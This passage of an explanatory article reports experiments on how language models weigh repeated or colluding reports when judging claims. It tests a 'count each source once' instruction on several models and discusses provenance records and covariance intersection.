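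The simulation assumed that the program misses each copy independently. To check this, the researchers made 20 sets of ten machine rewrites and applied the test of names and figures. The test missed 6% of the rewrites, and the misses were concentrated in a few sets. It missed at least one rewrite in 15% of the sets, compared with the 46% expected if misses were independent. A liar may therefore gain less from extra copies than the simulation suggests.

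Metales and colleagues also inserted the claims into 15,084 real articles and ran both text comparisons on the articles. The table shows the share of claims that two judges accepted when they saw all the reports and when they saw only one per group.

| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per group | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |
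| Copied lies | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| Reworded lies | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| Reworded lies with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| Colluding lies | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |

The results for copied lies are too favourable, because the researchers had used the same word-sequence program to find the articles that carried them. The results for reworded lies don't have this problem. Llama 3.2 accepted ten percentage points fewer of the true claims, because repetition had led it to accept true stories as well as false ones.

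Grouping did almost nothing against collusion. The two lying sources had written their reports separately, so there was no copying to find.

### Telling a model to count each source once

A developer can also leave all the reports in the prompt and tell the model to count each source once. To test whether this helps, Shao and colleagues gave models 2,976 yes-or-no cases from the generator behind their exact weights. Each case has two sources that make three reports apiece, and each report has a 65% chance of being right. The prompt stated how the reports arose, which source made each one, and how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other. The model then gave a probability.

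The added instruction told the model to "use only its earliest original report and count it once" for each source. Suppose yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and all six reports, three from each of two sources, say yes. If the three reports from each source are exact copies, yes is 77.5% likely, and following the instruction gives the right answer. If the errors in all six reports are independent, yes is 97.6% likely, but a model that follows the instruction still answers 77.5%.

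Without the instruction, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol were both within 0.1 percentage points of the exact answer in all but one or two cases. With it, they followed the rule faithfully and made the errors it produces. The instruction made a weaker model, Claude Haiku 5.5, more or less accurate depending on how dependent the reports were. The table gives the average squared distance from the exact probability.

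| Dependence between reports from one source | Opus 5.5 and Sol, with the instruction | Haiku 5.5, without it | Haiku 5.5, with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.044 | 0.014 | 0.043 |
| 0.3 | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.025 |
| 0.6 | 0.012 | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.001 |

An error of 0.044 means the answers were typically about 21 percentage points off. Haiku 5.5 overcounted dependent reports. At a dependence of 1, it gave three agreeing reports from one source almost as much weight as three independent ones, so the instruction corrected nearly all of its error. At low dependence, following the instruction discarded more evidence than Haiku had been overcounting.

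GPT-6 Luna, which answered without reasoning, often repeated the starting probability as if there were no reports. When the reports were independent, the instruction reduced its error from 0.079 to 0.065, even though Luna gave the rule's answer in only 165 of 744 cases. In almost all of those 165, the rule's answer equaled the starting probability. The instruction seems to have helped mainly by making Luna give the reports more weight.

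Counting each origin once can therefore help a model whose errors are larger than those the rule introduces. It may still fail to help, because the model may not respond to the instruction as intended. Gemma 3, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, got worse at a dependence of 0.3 even though its errors were larger than the rule's without the instruction. Shao and colleagues recommend testing a model with and without the instruction on questions with known answers.

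Using only each source's earliest report can select a report that the source's other two contradict. Taking the majority answer of each source's three reports instead would reduce the rule's expected error at a dependence of 0 from 0.045 to 0.019. Shao and colleagues also tried a milder note, which said that copies add nothing but different original reports from one source may add something. This note almost never did harm, but it helped Haiku far less than the strict rule when the reports were fully dependent.

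Real prompts rarely state how dependent the reports are. In a follow-up with 998 of the cases, the researchers withheld the exact figures and described the dependence only in words. Opus 5.5 and Sol came within 0.1 percentage points of the original exact answer in 319 and 435 cases, whereas both had done so in all 998 when given the figures. Some of this drop was unavoidable, because the models no longer had enough information to calculate that answer. The follow-up did not include the count-once instruction, so we don't know whether it would help strong models when the dependence is described only in words.

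### What provenance records could certify

A more direct approach is to record where reports come from instead of inferring it from the text. Metales and colleagues point to evidence that journalists already use, such as agency credits, company ownership and publication times.

Bara describes a full provenance record as a network of observations, documents, models and reports, with an arrow wherever someone could have used one item to produce another. A simpler record would list only the original observations behind each report. Either record could reveal that two articles rely on the same survey, but a reader also needs an estimate of the dependence between the articles, such as Wu's ρ, to judge how much the second one adds.

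To establish that a report adds no evidence about a claim, a record would have to show that the report's author used only reports the reader had already counted and material with no further information about the claim. A photocopier meets this condition, but a language model may not, because its training can be a second origin, which a record of the documents it read for the report would not include.

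Confirming that two reports are independent is harder, because records can't rule out a connection that nobody wrote down. Two historians might cite different newspapers that both took a wrong date from the same announcement. If nobody recorded where the newspapers got the date, the historians' reports would appear to have separate origins. Similarly, two sources that privately agree on a lie leave no trace of the agreement unless one of them records it.

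The people who make the records may also have reasons to falsify them. If readers give more weight to independent reports, a source gains by hiding what it copied, and a group of sources gains by inventing separate origins. Bara leaves open how to make honest records worthwhile for everyone involved.

Honest sources may also have good reasons for secrecy. A journalist might want to show that two reports come from different informants without naming either. Bara suggests that cryptography could let people prove that two lists of origins do not overlap while keeping the lists secret. Such a proof would still not cover origins that someone had left off the lists.

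For cases where the dependence between sources is unknown, Bara points to covariance intersection, which engineers use to combine measurements without overstating their precision. If ten equally precise estimates of one quantity might share all their errors, the method treats the combined estimate as no more precise than a single one. This avoids counting copies as extra evidence, but it also gives ten historians who each checked the archive no more weight than one.
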